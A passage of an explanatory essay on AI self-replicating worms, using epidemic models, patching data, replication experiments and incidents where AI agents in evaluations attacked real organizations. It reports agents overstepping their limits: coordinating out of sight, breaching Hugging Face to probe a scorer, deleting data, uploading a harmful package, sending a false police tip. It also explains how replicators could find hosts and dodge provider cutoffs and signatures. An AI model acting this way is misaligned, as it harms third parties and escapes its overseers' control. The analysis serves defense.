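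An average like this can mislead, because a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months pull it down. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it, the average would be minus 7 days, although nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. In one real case, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), a group of suspected Chinese spies used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix came out in November 2026.

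The security company Rapid7 instead measured the time from a flaw's disclosure to its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the median falling from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. In the later figures, about half the flaws were listed within 5 days, and the mean is much higher because a minority took far longer.

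Owners are getting slower at fixing known flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the same government list in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median presumably covers only the flaws that owners did fix, so the typical flaw probably stayed open longer than 43 days.

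AI doesn't explain this decline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in flaws found with AI. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, likewise does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs, and Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Qualys profits from that message, but Verizon's figures support it and show that human attackers were already outpacing human defenders before the surge.

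By November 2026 attackers were clearly using AI to exploit holes. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one criminal or espionage operation that no longer needed a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Every patch helps attackers, because comparing the old program with the new one shows where the flaw was. Owners who install a patch late may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

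The number of patches has also risen sharply. Microsoft released about 100 security fixes a month in 2025, and in 2026 it had released a total of more than 5,100 by its November release, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The 2026 total works out to about 460 a month. If owners still took 43 days to install each fix, the number of published fixes missing from their machines at any time would be 4.6 times as high as in 2025. To keep it at the 2025 level, they would have to install each fix within about nine days. Microsoft bundles its fixes, though, so installing 460 may take little more work than installing 100.

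Most flaws have never mattered much in practice. Of about 95,000 given official identification numbers in 2026, around 200, or roughly one in 475, were on the government's list of flaws known to have been exploited by November. If that ratio holds, defenders can patch the few that attackers use and leave the rest for later.

The ratio of one in 475 may not hold against AI, because human attackers may have ignored most flaws for lack of time rather than because the flaws were useless. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Hackaday reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working attacks, at a total cost of about $1.2 million. These attacks give full control of a machine to an intruder who is already in it, but they don't get the intruder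 in. More than half of the reproduced flaws were usable, at a cost of about $1,300 each.

### AI on the defenders' side

OpenAI ran that search for the defenders and is reporting the flaws to the kernel's developers. Attackers can use the same skill. The clearest measurement of what it can do for defenders comes from a contest.

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The systems ran for about 143 hours. The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training, and a repair counted only if the program still worked afterwards.

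Together, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the agency's widely quoted cost of $152 per task covers any successful submission, including one that only demonstrates that a flaw exists, so it is not the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 and repaired 43 flaws, which comes to about $8,300 per repaired flaw. That figure is somewhat too high, because several teams often worked on the same flaw and the money also paid for other tasks.

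The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They repaired 11 of the Java flaws but, according to CyberScoop, none of the C flaws. Much of the internet's basic software is written in C, including the Linux kernel, so this was a serious gap in mid-2025. The scored projects also came with small programs that feed test inputs to the software, and real projects often lack such programs.

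In 2026 AI companies began giving defenders access to stronger models before releasing them to the public. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and invited roughly 150 more organizations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The partners searched their own software with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

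Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Maintainers normally get 90 days to make repairs, so it was too early to judge, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which 7,349 had published details and 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

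These figures probably understate the repairs. Anthropic warned in May that it was likely to miss some fixes, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck attributes 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the list marks as fixed. Many findings also need no repair. About 1,650 were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, which transfers data for many other programs, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, though rejecting a false report also takes work. Even if the true number of fixes were ten times as high, it would be less than 6 percent of the findings.

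Companies that repair their own code do much better. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies employ people to do this and don't need anyone else's permission, whereas open-source maintainers are often volunteers. The group that coordinates security reports for many JavaScript projects stopped work for almost three weeks in September and October so that its members could rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency came up during the break, but a worm could have spread before they returned.

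Speeding up one step still leaves the delays in the others. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. The companies that package the software then have to release the patch. In mid-October, the Linux developers fixed a flaw that let attackers in over the network without a password, but two of the largest distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, had still not released the fix two weeks later, at the end of the month. If owners then take 43 days to install it, the whole process lasts about 71 days. Writing the patch in 45 minutes instead of two weeks would shorten that to about 57 days.

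Defenders can also shorten the later steps, at some risk. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished testing them, according to Help Net Security. Many owners wait to install patches because a faulty one can stop a machine from working. If AI could also test patches reliably, owners would have less reason to wait.

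Early access helps most if attackers would have found the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, say that other researchers have several times found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. They now release fixes more often for this reason. If a worm would have found 30 routes, each open on 5 percent of machines, and defenders find and close 27 of them first, the share of machines with at least one open route falls from 79 percent to 14 percent. Closing 27 of 30 would be hard, though, and a route counts as closed only once owners have installed the patch.

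### Devices that nobody updates

Patching can't lower the share of machines that are exposed below the share that never get patched. If 15 percent are never patched and each of those has at least one way in, a worm that tries ten machines from each infected one will have an R of at least 1.5, however quickly everyone else patches. If owners replaced or disconnected just over a third of the neglected machines, R could fall below 1.

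These machines also become easier to attack as they age. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes a usable flaw in a device's software. A device that gets no updates then has a 41 percent chance of having a known hole after five years and an 88 percent chance after 20. If AI raised the yearly chance to 50 percent, the five-year figure would be 97 percent. Christian Schwalbe, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom's business unit for connected devices, discussed devices that run for 20 years in an interview with Help Net Security and identified the forgotten ones as the greatest risk.

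Some of the neglected devices protect other machines. In November 2026 the security company SonicWall urged customers to replace an old generation of its firewalls immediately. A firewall stands between a company's network and the internet, so a hole in it exposes the machines behind it. Kutscher reports that spies target routers and similar equipment because these devices usually can't run the software that detects intruders. In some cases the spies stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep the relevant records for only 90 days.

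Finding flaws faster can make machines that don't get updates less safe, because publishing a flaw tells more people how to get in and no patch follows. On machines that do get updates, a patch soon stops attackers from using a flaw that defenders have found. Defenders could keep flaws in unpatched machines secret, but attackers with similar AI models may find them anyway. AI might eventually help by writing patches for devices whose makers have abandoned them, though someone would still have to install them on machines that their owners have forgotten.

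### Segmentation and whole classes of flaw

Some defenses, such as segmentation, work against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they don't depend on patching flaws before an attacker finds them. On an undivided network of 1,000 machines with 40 percent exposed, a worm can get into 400 of them. If the owner divides the network into 20 groups of 50 and blocks most traffic between them, a worm that enters one group finds only about 20 exposed machines there. To leave only 20 machines exposed on the undivided network, the owner would have to patch enough of them to cut the exposed share from 40 percent to 2 percent.

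The worm then has to cross into other groups, so the groups have their own reproduction number. If it infects 20 machines in a group and each has a 4 percent chance of infecting a new group, each infected group infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the chance is 6 percent, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep going. The barriers between groups don't have to be perfect, but larger groups need better ones.

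Guan and colleagues recommended segmentation but didn't test it. Its weak points are the machines and passwords that have to work across the barriers. Many companies configure all their computers from one central server, and in November 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Puppet Enterprise, a program that does this. A worm that took over such a server could reach every segment at once. An AI that plans would have good reason to look for one, whereas a worm that can't plan would reach one only by luck or because its author had thought to target it.

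Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero-trust" designs, in which a machine has to prove that it has permission for each request, even to other machines on the same network. This makes a compromised machine less useful to an attacker. Similarly, if logging in requires a second proof of identity besides a password, a worm can't get in with just a stolen password, even one that nobody knows has leaked.

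How much patching would help depends on how attackers usually get in, and security companies disagree about that. Verizon (2026) found that 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws were a more common starting point than stolen passwords. Rapid7 attributes only 7 percent of the intrusions it saw to flaws and 44 percent to valid accounts that didn't require a second proof of identity. The companies see different customers and count differently. If Rapid7's figures are closer to what a worm would encounter, even perfect patching would leave most of the worm's routes open.

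Programmers can also remove whole classes of flaws. C lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and many attacks depend on such errors. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of them automatically. Microsoft and the developers of Google's Chrome browser have each estimated that about 70 percent of their serious flaws were memory errors. Suppose that 21 of a worm's 30 routes depend on memory errors. Removing those leaves nine and lowers the exposed share from 79 to 37 percent.

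Nine routes may still be enough for a worm, and a safer language doesn't prevent every kind of mistake. Two-thirds of the real flaws in DARPA's contest were in programs written in Java, which is one of the safer languages. Removing software that a machine doesn't need does more, because it also removes all the undiscovered flaws in that software. Rewriting the software that people do need takes years, and old versions remain on devices that nobody updates. AI could greatly reduce the work of rewriting, but maintainers would have to review far more new code than a patch contains, and many already can't keep up with patches.

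## Whether an AI replicator can find enough computing power

A classic worm needs little from a machine besides a flaw it can exploit. Slammer, for example, could run on any computer with the vulnerable database software. A worm that plans also needs a machine that can run its model, or a connection to one. Many of the machines it could break into are too weak to run the model. Better models also tend to need stronger machines, so a more capable replicator has fewer possible hosts. A virus doesn't face this trade-off because it doesn't need to run a model.

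### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer has to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. In gigabytes, they take up roughly

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits each, which is called quantization, cuts memory use to a quarter and usually makes the model slightly worse.

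| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | An ordinary recent laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | A server with eight data-center processors of 80 GB each |

The largest of these is the size of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that directed the copying in Anthropic's replication test. Real models often need more memory than the formula gives. ConfamNode's *Qwen3.5 9B quantized.w4a16* (2026) describes a compressed 9-billion-parameter model that shrank only from 19.3 to 11 gigabytes because its makers left some parts uncompressed. Running a model also takes memory for the text it is processing.

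The cheap television boxes that Anthropic tested have 4 gigabytes each, too little for even the smallest model in the table. Several weak devices can share a model by each holding part of it, but they then have to send data to one another for every word the model produces.

### More skill, fewer hosts

Suppose that each copy of a worm tries N machines before someone disconnects it, that it can get into a share *a* of them, and that a share *c* of all machines can run its model. If the two shares are independent, the number of new copies that can plan for themselves is

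R = N × a × c

Suppose each copy of a worm tries to break into 200 machines. With a small model, it gets into 5 percent of them and 20 percent of those can run it, so each copy produces two more on average (R = 2). With a large model, it gets into 40 percent, but only 1 percent of those can run it, so R is 0.8. The worm with the large model dies out because R is below 1, even though it breaks into eight times as many machines.

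The gain from extra skill is also limited. A worm that already gets into 5 percent of machines could at best get into all of them, which is 20 times as many. If the more skilled model can run on less than a twentieth as many machines, R falls no matter how skilled it is.

A worm that plans could improve its odds by trying to infect only machines with powerful graphics processors. R would then stay high at first, but the worm would run out of targets sooner.

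The trade-off becomes less severe as hardware improves and more computers come with models already installed. In October 2025, Import AI (2025) described prototype malware that ran without outside servers. Its developer said the technique worked only on high-end workstations, such as the developer's own gaming computer, and on a new class of PCs sold with AI hardware. Manufacturers unintentionally add hosts when they put that hardware into ordinary computers.

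Smaller models are also catching up with larger ones, which matters more for the next few years. The replication experiments of 2025 and 2026 show how much they have caught up.

### Two tests from early 2025

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, to measure the abilities that an AI system would need in order to replicate without human control. These abilities are obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing copies on new machines, and keeping the copies running for long periods. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. For example, the models could rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require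 and to set up copies that would last.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could make a working copy of themselves without human help. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Fudan systems already had their own model files and a machine that could run them, and they didn't have to break into another computer. Their task resembles one of RepliBench's four parts, installing a copy. A system that can install itself on a suitable machine it is given has solved a real problem, but it would still need to obtain a machine on its own.

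### A strong model that copies a weaker one

Palisade Research's experiment of May 2026 also required the agent to break into a machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air et al.) describes the task. The agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain passwords, and start a model on the machine hosting the application, along with a copy of the agent's own instructions and supporting software. The researchers had planted four kinds of flaws.

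Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Neither copied itself, because their weights are on their companies' servers, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model from the Qwen family instead. Of the Qwen models that did the whole job themselves, the one with 122 billion parameters succeeded in at most 19 percent of attempts and the newer one with 27 billion in 33 percent.

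The parent's skill therefore doesn't pass to its copies. If the parent and each copy get five attempts on machines like those in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 would produce about four copies. If those copies ran the 122-billion-parameter model, each would produce at most 0.95 copies on average, so the outbreak would slowly die out after a strong start. If they ran the 27-billion-parameter model, each would produce 1.65, and the outbreak would grow. An estimate of R from such an experiment should therefore use the success rate of the model that gets copied, not Opus's 81 percent.

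The smaller Qwen model was newer and better, and it also needed less hardware. Wizwand's *Autonomous Replication on target-1 citrusdrop* lists it as running on a single A100, a data-center processor from 2020, while the larger one needed two of the newer H100s. Here there was no trade-off between a model's skill and the number of machines that could host it.

All the targets had graphics processors that could run the model, but a real agent would have to discover for itself which vulnerable machines had enough computing power, as Live in the Future points out. The software also approved the agents' commands without human review. The success rates therefore estimate *a* for machines with planted vulnerabilities, and they don't measure *c*. Even so, Jamieson O'Reilly thought the experiment was probably the first demonstration of an AI model exploiting vulnerabilities to copy itself to a new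 server, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

### Fifteen television boxes

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator could do without powerful machines. Their post for Anthropic describes three experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

The first tested whether a small model could set up inference, the process of running a model, on hardware it didn't know. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about its own size, running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to Apple computers and data-center processors. People often fail at this step too, because each type needs different drivers and software.

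华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the researchers also let the small model ask the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for advice. Notes from earlier copies helped the small model, but this advice didn't, because the model couldn't work out what to ask when it got stuck. Occasional access to a better model may therefore help a replicator of this kind less than one would expect.

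The second experiment used the 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens per second. The researchers themselves divided a 26-billion-parameter model among the boxes, which were on one local network. Boxes in different homes would take longer to exchange data, so the model would probably run even more slowly.

The third experiment tested whether models could spread across a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Because the devices had no passwords, the researchers regard the result as an upper bound on real-world success, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes.

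Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. He is right about self-replication and hacking, because GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B instead of copying itself and had no security measures to bypass. But his objection doesn't apply to the first experiment, where a small model adapted to unfamiliar hardware that would have stopped a worm with fixed instructions.

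### How slow a slow replicator would be

Anthropic estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that the 26-billion-parameter model, running at the speed of the television boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host. At 0.39 tokens per second, that is enough time for about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The model would presumably spend most of that time reading error messages and trying again.

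A group of 15 boxes has to take over 15 more to double. If it works out the setup once and repeats it automatically on the other 14, it could double in three to six days. If it has to work out each box separately, doubling takes between 44 and 94 days. Only the faster rate fits the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect. Internet providers that quarantine infected customers as well as they did with Mirai could outpace anything that doubles more slowly than about every four days, so they would easily contain the slower replicator and might or might not contain the faster one.

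Even a doubling time of three days is about 30,000 times as long as Slammer's. Defenders would have time to study a copy, write a signature and persuade providers to act, none of which was possible against Slammer in 2003. But at that rate, one group would become about 130,000 after 17 doublings, in less than two months, which is less time than the Conficker Working Group needed to organize.

A botnet of that size would have little computing power. Kimwolf's two million devices would make about 133,000 groups of 15, and Anthropic estimates that together they could produce text about as fast as 40 H100 processors. A typical AI server holds eight H100s, so five servers would give an intruder about as much computing power as two million television boxes. To think faster, a replicator would do better to look for data centers, where the owners have more reason to watch their machines.

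One advantage of the television boxes is that 133,000 slow copies can work on many separate problems at once, and nobody can switch them all off together. Having many copies helps little with a task that requires one long chain of reasoning, because each group would still take about seven hours to produce a plan of 10,000 tokens.

### When small models might catch up

In October, the models that could replicate were too large for cheap devices, and the models that nearly fit could not replicate reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. GLM-5.2 has 25 times as many parameters, so this would allow many more machines to be hosts.

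The projection relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general benchmarks into one score. This is a weakness because two models can have the same score but differ in their ability to replicate. Small models can already do many of the separate steps of replication but make mistakes when they have to do all of them in sequence. A small improvement in reliability at each step can make a large difference. If replication took 20 steps, a model that completed each step 95 percent of the time would finish the sequence in 36 percent of attempts, while one that completed each step 99 percent of the time would finish in 82 percent. A model that scores well on short tasks may therefore still fail to replicate.

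The researchers call their date a rough estimate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that he would have expected the danger in the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic probably knew more than he did. Running the best small model through the same eight-device experiment, with no larger model directing it, would be the direct test.

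Passing that test would not make a television box a good host. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, nearly four times what one box has. Gaming computers and small office servers would become hosts first. There are far more of them than AI servers, and they would run the model hundreds of times faster than the boxes did.

### Carrying the model

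A replicator can carry its own model, use one that a company hosts, or control small programs on most of its machines from a few powerful ones. Anthropic's researchers don't expect replicators to take any single form. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they suggest one could be a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a model that rapidly breaks into data centers, or one that scams people for computing credits.

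A replicator that carries its model can run without anyone's permission. The model has to be open-weight or stolen, and developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Developers can train models to refuse to replicate, but Canal doubts that this training would hold. In tests with the research organization FAR.AI, his company found that "basically any strategy you Google" would remove a model's safeguards.

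Because of the trade-off between skill and hosts, defenders should start with the machines that can run the worm's model. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and only 200 can run it. If the company secures those 200 completely, the worm can't start a new planner there, even if thousands of the other machines are vulnerable. Similarly, in a population that Fine and colleagues imagined, vaccinating the small high-risk group prevented outbreaks.

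Patching and segmentation are the older defenses best suited to this problem, because they protect particular machines and work even if no one detects the worm. Segmentation has to block requests to a captured graphics processor as well as break-ins, because one such processor can run the model for many weak machines, as in the Toronto experiment.

### Calling a hosted model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A replicator that uses such a model can be tiny. An agent built with a program like OpenClaw is made up of software that anyone can download and a few text files containing its instructions, a description of its character and notes on what it has done. Copying the agent only requires copying the files and starting the software again. If the files totaled 100 kilobytes, they would be about a millionth the size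 of the largest model in Palisade's experiment, which took up 119 gigabytes.

An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers can use almost any internet-connected device as a host, and a more capable model doesn't require a more powerful device. If the provider releases a better model, the agent can switch to it, and every copy may become more capable overnight. If the agent has to leave one provider, it can take its files to another. A copy on a different model might behave differently, though, because the files record only part of what determines the agent's behavior.

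A replicator that uses a model hosted by a provider depends on a company that can cut it off. The provider sees every request, including those from copies that no antivirus program has found, and can close all the accounts behind them at once. Claude Opus 4.6, which had an 81 percent success rate in Palisade's test, is a hosted model. Anthropic could have stopped it by closing an account, but this would not have stopped the Qwen models it had already installed.

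Signatures and quarantine fit this case best of the old defenses, and the provider would apply them. It can search requests for text that the replicator's copies share and suspend the accounts that send it. But the copies can reword their files, and the provider also has to distinguish them from paying customers whose agents do similar things. The hardest case would be a replicator that ran on its victims' accounts, since suspending those would cut off the victims too.

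Using a hosted model also costs money. If each copy used $5 of computing a day, 10,000 copies would cost $50,000 a day. A replicator that stole access would leave the owner with an unexpected bill, which could reveal the theft as a symptom reveals an infection. One that paid for access would have to earn the money, competing with honest businesses that don't have to spend theirs on making copies. Identity checks, which the models in RepliBench had trouble with, would make it harder to open new accounts after a suspension.

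Cutting off a replicator's access to a hosted model stops it only if it can't get access elsewhere. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, so a copy refused by one could try another. Providers would have to share what they knew, as the domain registries did against Conficker. Until they did, the replicator could keep running through whichever company checked least carefully.

### Taking orders from a few strong machines

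The third arrangement puts a model on a few machines and a small conventional program on the rest. Michael Bailey expects a real AI botnet to work like this, and Anthropic's GLM-5.2 test came close to it. Weak devices can't plan, but here they count as hosts again because they can search for new machines, pass on data and carry out instructions.

An AI replicator needs much less computing per device if it can reuse a plan. Mirai's developers had to adapt their program only once for each new type of device, and an AI could do the same. If it took 150 hours to work out how to infect one kind of television box, and there were 100,000 identical boxes, it would spend about five seconds of planning per box. Tom's Hardware calls this a hybrid approach, in which ordinary code does the routine work and the model handles anything unexpected. The estimates of doubling times in days would then apply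 only to unfamiliar devices, and the replicator could spread through familiar ones as fast as any other worm.

Such a worm would closely resemble Conficker, with an AI in place of its author, and defenders could again try to cut the weak machines off from the strong ones that direct them. How well this works depends on how many strong machines each weak machine has addresses for. If defenders disconnect 90 percent of the strong machines and each weak machine has only one address, 90 percent of the weak machines lose contact. If each has five addresses, chosen independently, only 59 percent (0.9⁵) lose contact, and the others might pass new addresses on to them, as Conficker's copies passed updates to one another.

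The programs would stay on the weak machines after losing contact. They could no longer respond to new defenses, but if they could still infect other devices by themselves, they would keep doing so, as the early versions of Conficker did.

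## Whether harm requires spread at all

Health workers and network engineers judge their defenses by how few hosts become infected. For smallpox this was a good measure, because halving the cases roughly halved the deaths. It works for many computer worms too. A botnet of 200,000 hijacked cameras can send about twice as much traffic to a website as one of 100,000.

The harm done by an AI that plans need not depend on how many machines it infects. If it knows which machine holds a company's only backups, it can target that one and ignore the others. It may not need a second machine at all if it can persuade or pay a person to act for it. A defender who measured success by the number of infected machines would then wrongly conclude that the defense was working.

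### Two outbreaks with the same R

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines. Losing an ordinary one costs $1,000, but losing the one that controls production costs $50 million. Two worms each start on one machine and have an R of 0.8, so each infects an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 machines in total.

One worm infects machines at random. An infection costs the company about $6,000 on average, so five cost about $30,000. Usually, though, five cost only $5,000, because the chance of hitting the critical machine is about 1 in 2,000. The other worm targets the critical machine and infects it.

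| | R = 0.8 | R = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected, on average | 5 | 1.7 |
| Expected damage if the worm strikes at random | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damage if it reaches the critical machine first | $50,004,000 | $50,001,000 |

The random worm would have to infect about 8,300 machines to do as much damage as the second worm does with five. Halving R prevents two-thirds of the random worm's damage but almost none of the second worm's. Better protection for the critical machine would do little against the random worm, but if it cut the second worm's chance of getting in to 10 percent, that worm's expected damage would fall to about $5 million, although R would hardly change.

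The example assumes that the second worm already knows where to go and how to get in. A real worm might have to pass several barriers first. With three barriers and a 50 percent chance of passing each, a single copy would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, but at least one of ten independent copies would succeed 74 percent of the time. Spreading can therefore help a planner reach its target even if it has no use for the other machines, and defenses that limit spread still reduce that risk.

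Replicators that don't plan can also do harm out of proportion to their numbers. Slammer disabled an emergency call center's terminals without targeting them. Disruptions can also happen without an attacker. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a disruption at the US Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026 was linked to installing a router, after a government minister had aired speculation that superintelligence was responsible.

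### Attackers who already choose their targets

People have begun to use AI for targeted break-ins that involve no self-copying. In August and September 2026, attackers used a program called Cairn, which lets a language model carry out an intrusion step by step, against at least 19 organizations. They broke into or took data from 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks think one person or a small team ran the whole campaign. The attackers accessed more than a million member records at one teachers' union.

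Breaking into one well-chosen supplier can also give an attacker a route to many customers. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state used a similar program, ARTEX, in an attack on a cloud backup service. The group then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organizations. A count of infected machines would miss most of the backup service's value to the group.

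There is less evidence of AI systems acting on their own initiative to do harm through people. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a July 2026 case in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide. The article gives few details, but such a message could send officers to an innocent person's door without infecting any computer.

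### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the largest known case of AI agents attacking a real organization without anyone telling them to. To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of the AI evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents because there were so many records to read, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

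Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data. They also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform, and into OpenAI's own research systems.

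Neither account describes an agent copying its model to another machine. OpenAI had started all the agents that took part, and participation spread among them. Within three hours of the first message on the main message board, 53 agents had posted, so the number doubled about every half hour. Growth then slowed, reaching 76 agents after six hours, and more joined when OpenAI launched new batches. Some agents read the messages and refused to help, but more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the board during the attack joined in.

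Quarantine would therefore have helped here even though nothing was copying itself. If the agents had been unable to reach one another, each would have had to work out every step alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even very long-running single agents probably could not have.

The attack began on 11 July and had already faded when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but OpenAI can't have been responding to the attack, because it didn't know that its agents were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had moved on to its internal systems, and the company began stopping the test runs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,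 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it already had.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. One internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant.

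### The cases Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described break-ins at three organizations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they had been given it by mistake.

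The four incidents involved seven test runs, and in each run a single copy of a model worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models did different kinds of damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
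- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public library of software.
- An internal research model broke into one company's systems after scanning about 9,000 targets.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

The package that Mythos 5 uploaded comes closest to an outbreak. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, it was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Nothing in the accounts suggests that those systems passed it on. Epidemiologists would call this a common-source outbreak, where R is zero because no patient infects another. Food poisoning from one kitchen is an example, and it ends when the kitchen closes. Most of the known harm came from one of the 15 systems, which belonged to a security company. The model used credentials it obtained there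 to get into a database.

The research model stopped on its own after identifying the company as unrelated to its exercise. That may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most cases when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record. There is no sign that anyone interrupted the other runs because of the break-ins, which Anthropic discovered only months later. The two organizations Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

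After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

### Whether someone can still switch it off

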